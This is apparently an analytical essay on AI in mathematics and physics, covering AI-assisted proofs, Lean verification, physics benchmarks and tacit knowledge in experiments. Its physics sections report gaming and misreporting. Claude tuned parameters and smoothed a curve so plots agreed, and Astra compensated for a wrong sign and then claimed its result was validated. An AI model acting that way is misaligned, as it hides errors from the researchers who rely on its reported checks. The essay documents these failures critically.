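The Riemann zeta function starts as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where s has real part ½. The locations of the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if Riemann was right, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

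AI had already made progress on the zeta function. When Anthropic asked Claude about the Riemann Hypothesis, the model couldn't resolve it but found a different, new result. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI had also proved that the function's zeros lie within 3/8 of Riemann's line. Mathematicians had long known only that they lie within 1/2 of it.

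On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalized version for a related family of functions. Alpöge guided the approach, but by his account Claude's share of the work grew as they went on. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

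Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Anyone who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct. People had written it before Claude found the proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes.
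- The code compiles, meaning that Lean runs through it without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
- The code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* his own checks of the proof, run on computers at the University of Waterloo. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. Andrew Sutherland at MIT also published checks. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's group confirmed the shorter version too.

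Mathematicians therefore knew within a day that the hypothesis was true, but understanding why takes longer. Rubinstein is also writing a human-readable guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November draft was 265 pages and still took thirteen key statements from the Lean version without proving them.

### How fast an algorithm can be

Theoretical computer scientists study how many steps a computation takes, and they prove their results as mathematicians do. One of their oldest questions is how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. The standard method since the 1960s, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N steps for N data points.

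One of OpenAI's October results reduced this to about N (log N)^0.9999999999999 (the number of nines is approximate). For a million data points, log N (in base 2) is about 20, so the saving is roughly three steps in every ten trillion. The result mattered only because it showed that N log N was not the limit. On 24 November OpenAI reduced the number of steps to about N √(log N). For a million data points, that is about 4.5 times fewer than N log N, ignoring constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain in practice.

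OpenAI also proved that no method built from the same kind of simple operations, known as linear gates, can do essentially better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by this lower bound than by the faster method. Programmers can test a fast method by running it, but only a proof can show that nothing faster exists, because the claim covers methods nobody has thought of.

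On the same day, OpenAI settled a similar question about multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and many computer scientists believed that the best possible method would need only about n². OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4. A day earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that theorists had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. So at least two companies can now produce results of this kind.

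### Is human proving over?

Aaronson thinks AI is ending the need for people to prove theorems. In September he wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", only for enjoyment or to help people understand. By the end of November he felt that even a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. A year earlier, he had doubted that AI could write a complete paper.

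The best reply is that people were still important in the most celebrated cases. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa found the route to the Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way to the Riemann hypothesis. Frank points out that people also gave the machines the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The record also consists of successes. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem, but the company announced a solution to only one.

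These points support a narrower claim than the critics might want, which is that people mostly contributed by choosing a direction while AI did a growing share of the proving. Companies also need less and less encouragement to attempt a problem. Willison suggests that a rumour of an unpublished solution may now be enough for someone to spend millions of dollars trying to solve the problem first. For a famous problem with a precise statement and a long literature, Aaronson is probably right that no person will have to find the proof unaided.

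Other mathematicians reply that there is more to mathematics than proving theorems. In an open letter that Frank quotes, leading mathematicians call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician, contrasts two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematicians advance by solving the problems on a list that people drew up fairly recently. In the "generative encounter" model, progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes and experience.

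Two examples support this view. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate. She told Aaronson that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics and that she couldn't follow it without AI help. Avigad and colleagues, who include leading experts on Lean, describe a company's AI-generated proof of a sphere-packing theorem that the original project team found easier to throw away than to clean up. The theorem wasn't in doubt, so the code was valuable only if mathematicians could build on it.

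Still, AI can also help with understanding. Claude and Anthropic's staff shortened the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days, and produced a longer edition meant to be readable. Moshkovitz used GPT-6 Astra to gather claims scattered across the Unique Games paper. She could imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. Avigad and colleagues single out the unit-distance result and Anthropic's earlier work on the zeta function as AI results that contributed to understanding and gave mathematicians something to build on. Claude's unrequested zeta result suggests that AI may not always need people to supply the question.

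The two camps disagree less about what AI can do than about what mathematics is for. If its purpose is human understanding, AI can't make people unnecessary, but it could still displace them from discovery and leave them to study a machine's proofs. It is less clear whether AI will become as good at choosing questions, inventing definitions and explaining ideas as it is at proving. No program can reliably score those skills, and they depend partly on judgement that mathematicians have never written down. If AI does learn best from automatic feedback, it should improve at them more slowly than at proving.

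### What Lean can't check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author excludes zero but accidentally assumes that c is smaller than a, then cⁿ is always smaller than aⁿ + bⁿ, and Lean accepts a short proof that doesn't establish the hard theorem.

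The gap between paper and code is also a practical problem. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily think so.

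A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, as long as Mathlib already has the necessary definitions. It had them for the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't yet have them for the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. A recent attempt just to state that conjecture took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has the same difficulty. The start-up Axiom produced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition would probably have left a real group off the list and made the theorem false.

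AI is therefore strongest in areas such as number theory and algorithms, where the problems are precise and the definitions are already in the library. It has less of an advantage in areas whose basic objects nobody has yet formalized well. This may change, because AI can write definitions too, though people will still need to read them.

Applied mathematics has a more lasting problem, because mathematicians there must also decide whether an equation describes the real world. Lean could check a proof that a flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, but it can't check whether real water ever does. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while water is made of molecules, so they would stop describing real water before its speed became infinite, and only measurements can show where that happens.

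## Theoretical physics: calculations, whole projects and the test of nature

The argument's second premise, that theoretical work is mostly reasoning whose results people can check without experiments or observations, is harder to defend in theoretical physics than in mathematics.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TheoPhysEval* that theoretical physicists first have to construct a theory, then decide which questions to ask about it, and then turn a question into something they can calculate. AI is already excellent at the calculation, but its record is weaker at the earlier stages.

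### Fifty unpublished calculations

In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem that he had solved but never published, so the model couldn't have seen the answer. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the model got it wrong but did better than Raju expected. He and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked specialists for more such problems and ended up with 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes.

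Each problem had to be relevant to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors took unpublished results from their notes. More often they changed parameters in a problem from one of their recent papers, which usually gives a new answer that nobody can guess from the old one. Supervisors often set new graduate students exercises like this. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve a problem in a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

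These rules excluded important open questions, because anyone who had answered one would publish the answer. But Raju's team kept problems that AI could solve, so the collection is closer to a fair sample of hard calculations than to a set chosen to make AI fail.

Answers in physics are often formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms, so the team added specific values to such questions to let graders compare numbers. For example, one contributor asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons inside a solid. The team supplied the axion's speed, two possible masses and the properties of the solid, and graded the two resulting rates.

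Five agents tried every problem once with web search and once without. They could write and run code but got no hints.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

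With a single run each, differences of a few problems could easily be chance. The small effect of removing web search is more striking, because many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, and one uses notation that a person couldn't understand without looking up the paper it came from. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

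GPT-6 Astra at first scored nearly 90%. When the team showed the model the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the solutions. The experts checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them, and Astra's answers then matched theirs. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had supplied one of the wrong answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day and that it has comments on nearly all of them.

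This correction method slightly favors Astra, because it would have missed any case where Astra and an expert made the same error, though that is unlikely when the answer is a long string of digits. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, so the team couldn't rule out that a few answers had leaked.

No agent solved the problem that Astra failed. The solver is given a curve and has to find the differential equation that produced it. The question writer started with the equation, whereas the solver has to work backwards with less information, and the intended answer also depends on a loose reading of the wording. Raju's team kept the problem because researchers often have to make sense of slightly imprecise data.

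### A black-hole problem step by step

One of the 50 problems asks for the "Page time" of a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. A black hole gives off radiation, and the entropy of that radiation (roughly, how strongly it is entangled with what is left of the black hole) rises at first. If quantum mechanics is right, the entropy has to stop rising at some point, called the Page time.

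In holography, a branch of theory that turns some quantum questions into geometry, this entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that meets certain conditions. One of the two candidate surfaces crosses the horizon, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a sheet at the edge of the space, and its area stays the same. The Page time is when the two areas are equal. If the growing area started at 2 and gained 0.5 per unit of time, and the fixed area were 5, the Page time would be (5 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 6.

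Finding the real areas takes four steps.

1. **Find the earlier work.** Raju, Karch and others had solved the same problem in a spacetime with five dimensions. The new question is about four.
2. **Adapt the equations.** In five dimensions the horizon enters through the factor 1 − u³, where u is a position and the horizon is at u = 1. In four dimensions the factor is 1 − u². The surfaces also extend in one fewer direction, which changes the formula for their area.
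3. **Solve them numerically.** The equations have no exact solution and break down at the ends of the surface. The usual remedy is to approximate the solution near the ends with a series and then use a "shooting" method. This means guessing an unknown starting value, following the curve to the other end, seeing how far it misses the required condition there, and adjusting the guess.
4. **Compare the areas** and find the time at which they are equal.

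Raju needed about a day to adapt his own earlier calculation. Gemini and GLM found the right paper on the web but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without the web, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces. Astra got the right answer using the web.

### From close supervision to one prompt

Less than a year earlier, a leading model had made the same kind of mistake as Gemini and GLM. In December 2025 Schwartz tried to get a complete paper from AI on a problem suited to a second-year graduate student. The task was to correct a prediction about the debris from particle collisions at a point where the standard approximations fail. According to his essay for Anthropic, every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper at once, so he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through 102 smaller tasks.

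Schwartz had a publishable paper after two weeks and 110 drafts, when such a project usually takes about a year. But Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree and smoothed a curve to make it look better. It had also copied the formula the whole paper depended on from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this error, though Claude could fix it once he pointed it out.

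In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former theorist who writes the 4gravitons blog, challenged AI companies to solve a hard problem from his old field. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) explains that he wanted a calculation that seemed out of reach because of the computing it required. He thought this would be a more solid test than a problem that needed a new idea, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it.

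The problem concerned scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a particular way. Physicists approach the exact answer by adding a series of corrections called loops. The work grows exponentially with each loop, and most calculations stop at two or three. For six particles in a theory called planar N=4 super Yang–Mills, a group led by Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had advanced from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. This theory is a simplified relative of the Yang–Mills theories that underlie the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, and theorists use it to test their methods.

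Two physicists at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5.1, a model already on sale, to calculate scattering amplitudes to nine loops by the end of the month. They gave it one prompt describing the problem and then asked only for progress reports every few hours, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Claude used a method called the bootstrap, which Dixon's group had helped develop. Physicists write down every function that the answer could be and use physical laws to eliminate candidates. Suppose the answer must have the form a + bx + cx². If a symmetry requires the same value at x and −x, then b = 0. If the function must vanish at x = 1, then c = −a. If its value at x = 0 is known to be 2, only 2 − 2x² is left. The nine-loop answer has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and Claude calculated all of them by two independent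 routes, each costing $1,000 to $2,000. The two routes agreed, and Dixon then checked the result independently.

Von Hippel's blog post *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) describes the calculation as much easier than a Millennium problem, because physicists had already set out a clear recipe over several papers. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid von Hippel for his guest post, and he hasn't seen the logs of the run. But Dixon's check, the published files and public access to the same model make exaggeration unlikely.

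Senior theorists are also using AI. Kagan-Kans reports that Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers and that Juan Maldacena has acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Maldacena uses them to search the literature and do calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". In October a Turkish physicist wrote that Claude had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Still, Chandra and colleagues wrote the same month that no agent working alone had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

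### Whole research projects

TheoPhysEval gave agents questions that a physicist had already made precise. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much more of the research process. Its 56 tasks come from the research of 42 physicists, who reported spending an average of about 270 days on each original project. Four of the tasks are based on papers in *Nature*.

An agent gets a short brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, carry out the work and submit both numerical results and a paper. A program checks the numbers. Another AI agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, then grades the paper and the way the agent worked, using criteria that the physicist behind the project helped to write. Some criteria are "blockers", which every valid answer must meet. The others earn 0, 1 or 2 points and have a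 weight from 1 to 10. If the numbers are right and the work meets every blocker:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

A paper that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it earns full points on the other criteria. Suppose a task has two other criteria, with weights of 8 and 2, and a paper passes every blocker and earns 1 point on the first and 2 on the second. It scores 100 × (8 + 4) ÷ 20, or 60.

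Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 27.4% (46 of 168 attempts). It passed 25 of the 56 tasks at least once in three tries, but only eight all three times. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2% of its attempts at its highest effort setting and 19.6% at the next-highest.

Physicists also read all 168 of Astra's attempts at the lower of those two settings and labelled the causes of failure. An attempt could have several labels. Of the 143 attempts that had originally failed, 48% lacked rigorous thinking, 34% lacked physical intuition, 27% contained mistakes with the literature and 26% didn't follow the instructions properly. Errors of physics or gaps in knowledge were less common.

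The most telling lapse in rigour was circular checking, in which an agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. In a project on how polymers scatter radiation, Astra kept an incorrect rule for a sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. It then claimed to have validated the result, although it recorded the unsolved problem in its own appendix. The intuition Astra lacked was often practical. In a project on soldering circuit boards, it overlooked that too much solder makes short circuits more likely.

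A low pass rate on long projects isn't surprising, even for an agent that calculates almost perfectly, because small errors add up, as in the hypothetical laboratory procedure. A researcher can go back and repair a bad step, but circular checking prevents this, which is why it matters so much.

The pass rule is also strict. Opus got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but more than a third of those failed on the written criteria. In a project on quantum cryptography, Astra computed the results correctly but left out what they meant for security and missed key earlier papers. The graders wrongly failed nine of Astra's attempts, and correcting these errors raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The physicists' own papers scored 96.2% on average under the same criteria, but that isn't a fair comparison, because the criteria come from the same projects as the papers. A better comparison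 would be with a competent physicist from outside the project who had the same ten hours.

A second test, with different tasks and somewhat older models, gave similar results. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 computational investigations based on published studies, mainly of how matter responds to very intense or very short pulses of light. The agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Claude Opus 5, the strongest, fully answered the question in 32.7% of attempts. It met 85.6% of the criteria for setting up a problem correctly but only 52.8% of those for explaining the physical mechanism behind the result. Across all seven models, 36.2% of the attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10 on the separate parts still didn't fully answer the question.

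### Experimental physics on a computer

FrontierPhysics includes both theoretical and experimental projects, and its results show no clear gap between them, though one might be expected if theory were much easier for AI. The tasks fall into nine fields, such as astrophysics and fluid dynamics, and many combine theory with simulation or data analysis. Some fields have only four or five tasks, and You and colleagues consider the differences between fields uncertain.

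Astra's results don't divide clearly between theory and experiment either. It passed all three attempts at a theoretical project on the spectra of a chain of interacting quantum particles, and all three at interpreting signals from optical-fibre sensors on a railway axle. It failed every attempt at a theoretical project on electrons in graphene and at a project that used a simulated experiment.

In that simulated experiment, a laser drives a row of strontium atoms, which switch from a disordered pattern to an ordered one as the laser's frequency changes. The agent had to find the frequency at which this happens in a long row. The simulated apparatus held at most three atoms, so the agent had to build an accurate model from its measurements, simulate longer rows and extrapolate. Astra took more measurements than a real laboratory could take and never calibrated the device.

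Even the experimental projects therefore took place entirely on a computer. An agent could forget to calibrate the apparatus but couldn't misalign a laser, let the vacuum leak or break anything. The tests are good evidence about planning and interpreting experiments but almost no evidence about carrying them out. They also suggest that some of the practical knowledge behind experiments (the tacit knowledge in the argument's third premise) is hard for AI even without any physical work.

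### Why a consistent theory can be false

Even if an agent's calculation is perfect and another program has confirmed every line, it shows a physicist only what the theory implies, although the same check would be enough to establish a theorem in mathematics. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, says that theories have to be tested against nature, because a theory can be entirely consistent and still not describe it. Her remarks come from a New York Times article that appeared in Russian as Чанг (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*.

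A consistent theory can still be wrong about nature. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both consistent, but they predict slightly different orbits for Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers measured this in the nineteenth century, decades before Einstein explained it. Claude's nine-loop result is correct, but it applies to N=4 super Yang–Mills, a consistent theory that doesn't describe the particles in our universe.

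Physicists can sometimes test a theory against existing measurements. Mercury's orbit was already on record when Einstein needed it, and experimenters have very precisely measured the collision debris that Schwartz and Claude made predictions about. An agent can compare a theory with existing data as quickly as it can run any other program. So in areas with plenty of good data, theoretical physics comes closer to the premise than Carena's point might suggest.

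Quantum gravity is the opposite case. Physicists have long tried to combine Einstein's theory with quantum mechanics, and string theory is the best-known attempt. The proposals generally differ most clearly at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN reaches only about 10⁴ times that energy. With the same magnets, a circular collider's energy grows in proportion to its size, so the collider's 27-kilometre ring would have to be roughly 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck energy. Traces of quantum gravity might survive from the early universe, and tabletop experiments may one day show whether gravity is quantum at all, but no measurement so far has singled out one theory.

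An AI could write a thousand theories of quantum gravity that are self-consistent and agree with every measurement so far, and nobody would know which of them, if any, was true. Physicists can't test these theories by experiment either, so they rely on a shared sense of which ideas are promising. An AI would have to learn that sense without experimental results to show which ideas were right.

Even ordinary theoretical physics gives agents less feedback than mathematics does. The explanation that comes with Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, an agent designed for theoretical physics, is that the field involves no experiments, at least at first, and isn't formal enough for a proof checker such as Lean. Physicists do have other checks, such as whether a new formula reduces to a known one in a simple case. Each check that Schwartz told Claude to carry out exposed errors. By August, Claude was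 confirming the nine-loop result by a second, independent method, which is a good substitute for Lean when such a method exists.

### Taste in problems

Physicists use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems are worth working on, and Chandra and colleagues find that agents don't yet share theirs. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate too much on details that a person might find uninteresting. Agents also aren't good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when they get stuck, as a good researcher can. The team couldn't measure either weakness and says other researchers may have had different experiences.

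Taste in choosing problems is probably hard to learn for the same reason that quantum gravity is hard to settle. It can take decades to find out whether a problem was a good choice, and physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem good.

Taste may not remain exclusively human for long. The literature records which problems physicists pursued, which they dropped and which later work built on, so a model has examples to learn from. In mathematics, Claude has already found a worthwhile result that nobody had asked for. Some physicists are behaving as if AI might soon catch up. Janna Levin, a theoretical astrophysicist at Barnard College, told the Times that she wants to finish her current work before AI does, and that she says little about it in case somebody gives the idea to a model and publishes first.

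Even if physics still needs human taste, that may not protect many jobs, because a field in which AI does the calculations might need only a few people to choose them. The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed already see an explosion of new papers and wonder how to train students.

### A few months behind, or different in kind?

Physics may be following mathematics after a short delay. In a talk in September, Raju reported that the leading models could solve about 60% of his problems, and a few weeks later Astra had solved 49 of 50. On FrontierPhysics, Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5% of its attempts and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed nearly three times as many. In mathematics, the Navier–Stokes proof came about seven months after the First Proof challenge. If physics kept to the same timetable, an AI would solve a famous, precisely stated physics problem around May 2027. This extrapolation is crude,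 but it can be tested.

The other reading is that physics differs in kind, because its central problems aren't precisely stated and no program can check whether an answer is true. On this view, AI will take over more and more calculations, but building theories will still depend on people and experiments. Kagan-Kans suggests that physicists may, at least for a while, calculate less and return to a more conceptual way of working. Chandra and colleagues suggest that "stop and think" might replace the old advice to "shut up and calculate".

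The first reading fits well-defined calculations better, since hardly any delay is left there, and it may prove right for whole projects too. Most of the failures in FrontierPhysics happened because agents checked their work badly, missed papers or misjudged what mattered, not because they couldn't test ideas against nature. Newer models have tended to make these mistakes less often. On the evidence so far, the pass rate could rise a long way before the need for experiments became the obstacle.

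The second reading is right about choosing between theories that existing data can't separate. The premise fails there, because people can't check the result without new measurements. But the lack of those measurements holds back human theorists just as much as AI. So it doesn't follow that people will keep the work of constructing theories, only that neither they nor AI can finish it by reasoning alone.

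## Tacit knowledge: what scientists know but have not written down

When reasoning can't choose between theories, somebody has to make a measurement. The argument's third premise is that measuring takes tacit knowledge as well as hands and instruments. How AI could acquire that knowledge depends on why it is unwritten. Scientists could still write down what they never recorded, but AI would have to learn anything words can't express some other way than by reading.

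### Polanyi and Ryle

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarised it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "We can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers left, which brings the bicycle upright. Polanyi worked out that, for a given lean, the radius of the turn has to grow with the square of the speed. At a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 4.5 metres at 10 km/h and about 18 metres at 20 km/h. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and someone who had only read it would still be unable to ride.

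The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already separated knowing how from knowing that, most fully in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that water boils at 100 °C is knowing a fact, while knowing how to cook is a skill. Ryle attacked the view that a skill is only a set of rules that a person consults before acting. If a chess player had to consult a rule before every clever move, choosing and applying that rule would also take cleverness, which would require another rule, and so on without end. The player would never move a piece, so at some point people must be able to act without consulting a rule. Ryle's argument applies as much to a theorist choosing an equation as to a biologist holding a pipette.

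### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

The classic evidence that scientists depend on such knowledge is Harry Collins's study of a group that was trying to copy a new laser. In 1970 Collins was looking for a subject for his master's thesis in sociology, and he found the group by wandering around the laboratories of the University of Essex, according to Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021).

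The TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure", was designed to get more power out of a gas laser by running it at higher pressure. At high pressure, the electric current that energises the gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It announced the result in early 1970.

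By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes interviews at all seven and at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with internal reports, although several had tried. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it.

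The laboratories that got the laser working learned from one that had already done so, through visits and phone calls or by taking in someone who had worked there. Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the hosts didn't know which features of their laser mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, and the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group found this machining impossibly difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes roughly shaped with templates and a file, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

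Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Many of the early papers were little more than claims to have been first. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, which an American laboratory was trying to follow when he wrote. The laboratory began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. The study is therefore good evidence that the papers of the time weren't enough, but weaker evidence that a paper could never be enough.

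### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and riding a bicycle safely through traffic depends on it.

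**Relational.** The TEA laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, joined by a lead to the upper electrode. A newcomer working from the circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain that this laser would fail because it depended on very fast pulses and the long lead had too much inductance, which slows changes in current. People who had spent time with a working group mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could copy this without understanding inductance. The explanation spread later, and then anyone could read it.

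**Somatic.** Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists who wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They needed to know its quality factor, Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy:

time for the vibration to fall to 37% of its starting size = Q ÷ (π × frequency)

The small test crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 100 million means a decay time of about 13 minutes, and a Q of 20 million means less than 3. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million.

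The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any rubbing between the two wastes energy and makes Q look too low. The Russians had published the advice that a fatty film helps, and even suggested pork fat, but there are no words for exactly how much to use. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When he worked with a group in Glasgow, its members copied him and found that only some of them had suitable skin. One member judged the amount of grease by the band it left on the crystal, and told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much". In June 1999, during Chekhov's second visit, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. Collins wrote this study before he had settled on his three kinds of tacit knowledge, and he stresses that they usually occur together. Some of what the Glasgow group learned, such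 as using a much shorter thread, was relational.

Some tacit knowledge is collective, meaning that it belongs to a community. Collins also sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard detectors couldn't work. They all ignored it, though one admired its clear figures and well-explained equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the papers involved mostly cited one another, and it read like a typical attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to other physicists during their training, and nobody gives them a list of criteria.

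### The argument that tacit knowledge protects experimenters

These studies suggest a more exact version of the argument's third premise:

1. Experimental work depends on tacit knowledge.
2. AI can learn only what people have recorded.
3. People will not record this knowledge soon.
4. Theoretical work depends on tacit knowledge much less.

Therefore AI will displace theoretical fields before experimental ones.

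Experimental work depends on tacit knowledge, and not only in older cases like the laser and the sapphire. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 people who do laboratory work or fieldwork. The paper describes nuclear physicists who can feel through a handheld tool that a tiny fuel capsule isn't right, and a roboticist who improvised materials to get an experiment working at a remote volcano. The scientists thought AI couldn't match skills like these. But there were only 12 of them, and they had formed their opinions mostly by using chatbots, so the interviews are better evidence about the skills than about what AI will be able to do.

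How much protection tacit knowledge gives depends on its kind. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders learned from one another was relational, and that such knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It also tends to stop being tacit as people talk to each other, scientists work out why a habit works, or manufacturers build the skill into a product. By the time Collins published his study of the laser builders, two Canadian firms were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

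Collins and Thorne point out that new experiments keep producing tacit knowledge as older tacit knowledge becomes explicit. This protects people working on unfamiliar experiments from displacement better than it protects people who repeat established ones.

### Learning rules that nobody has stated

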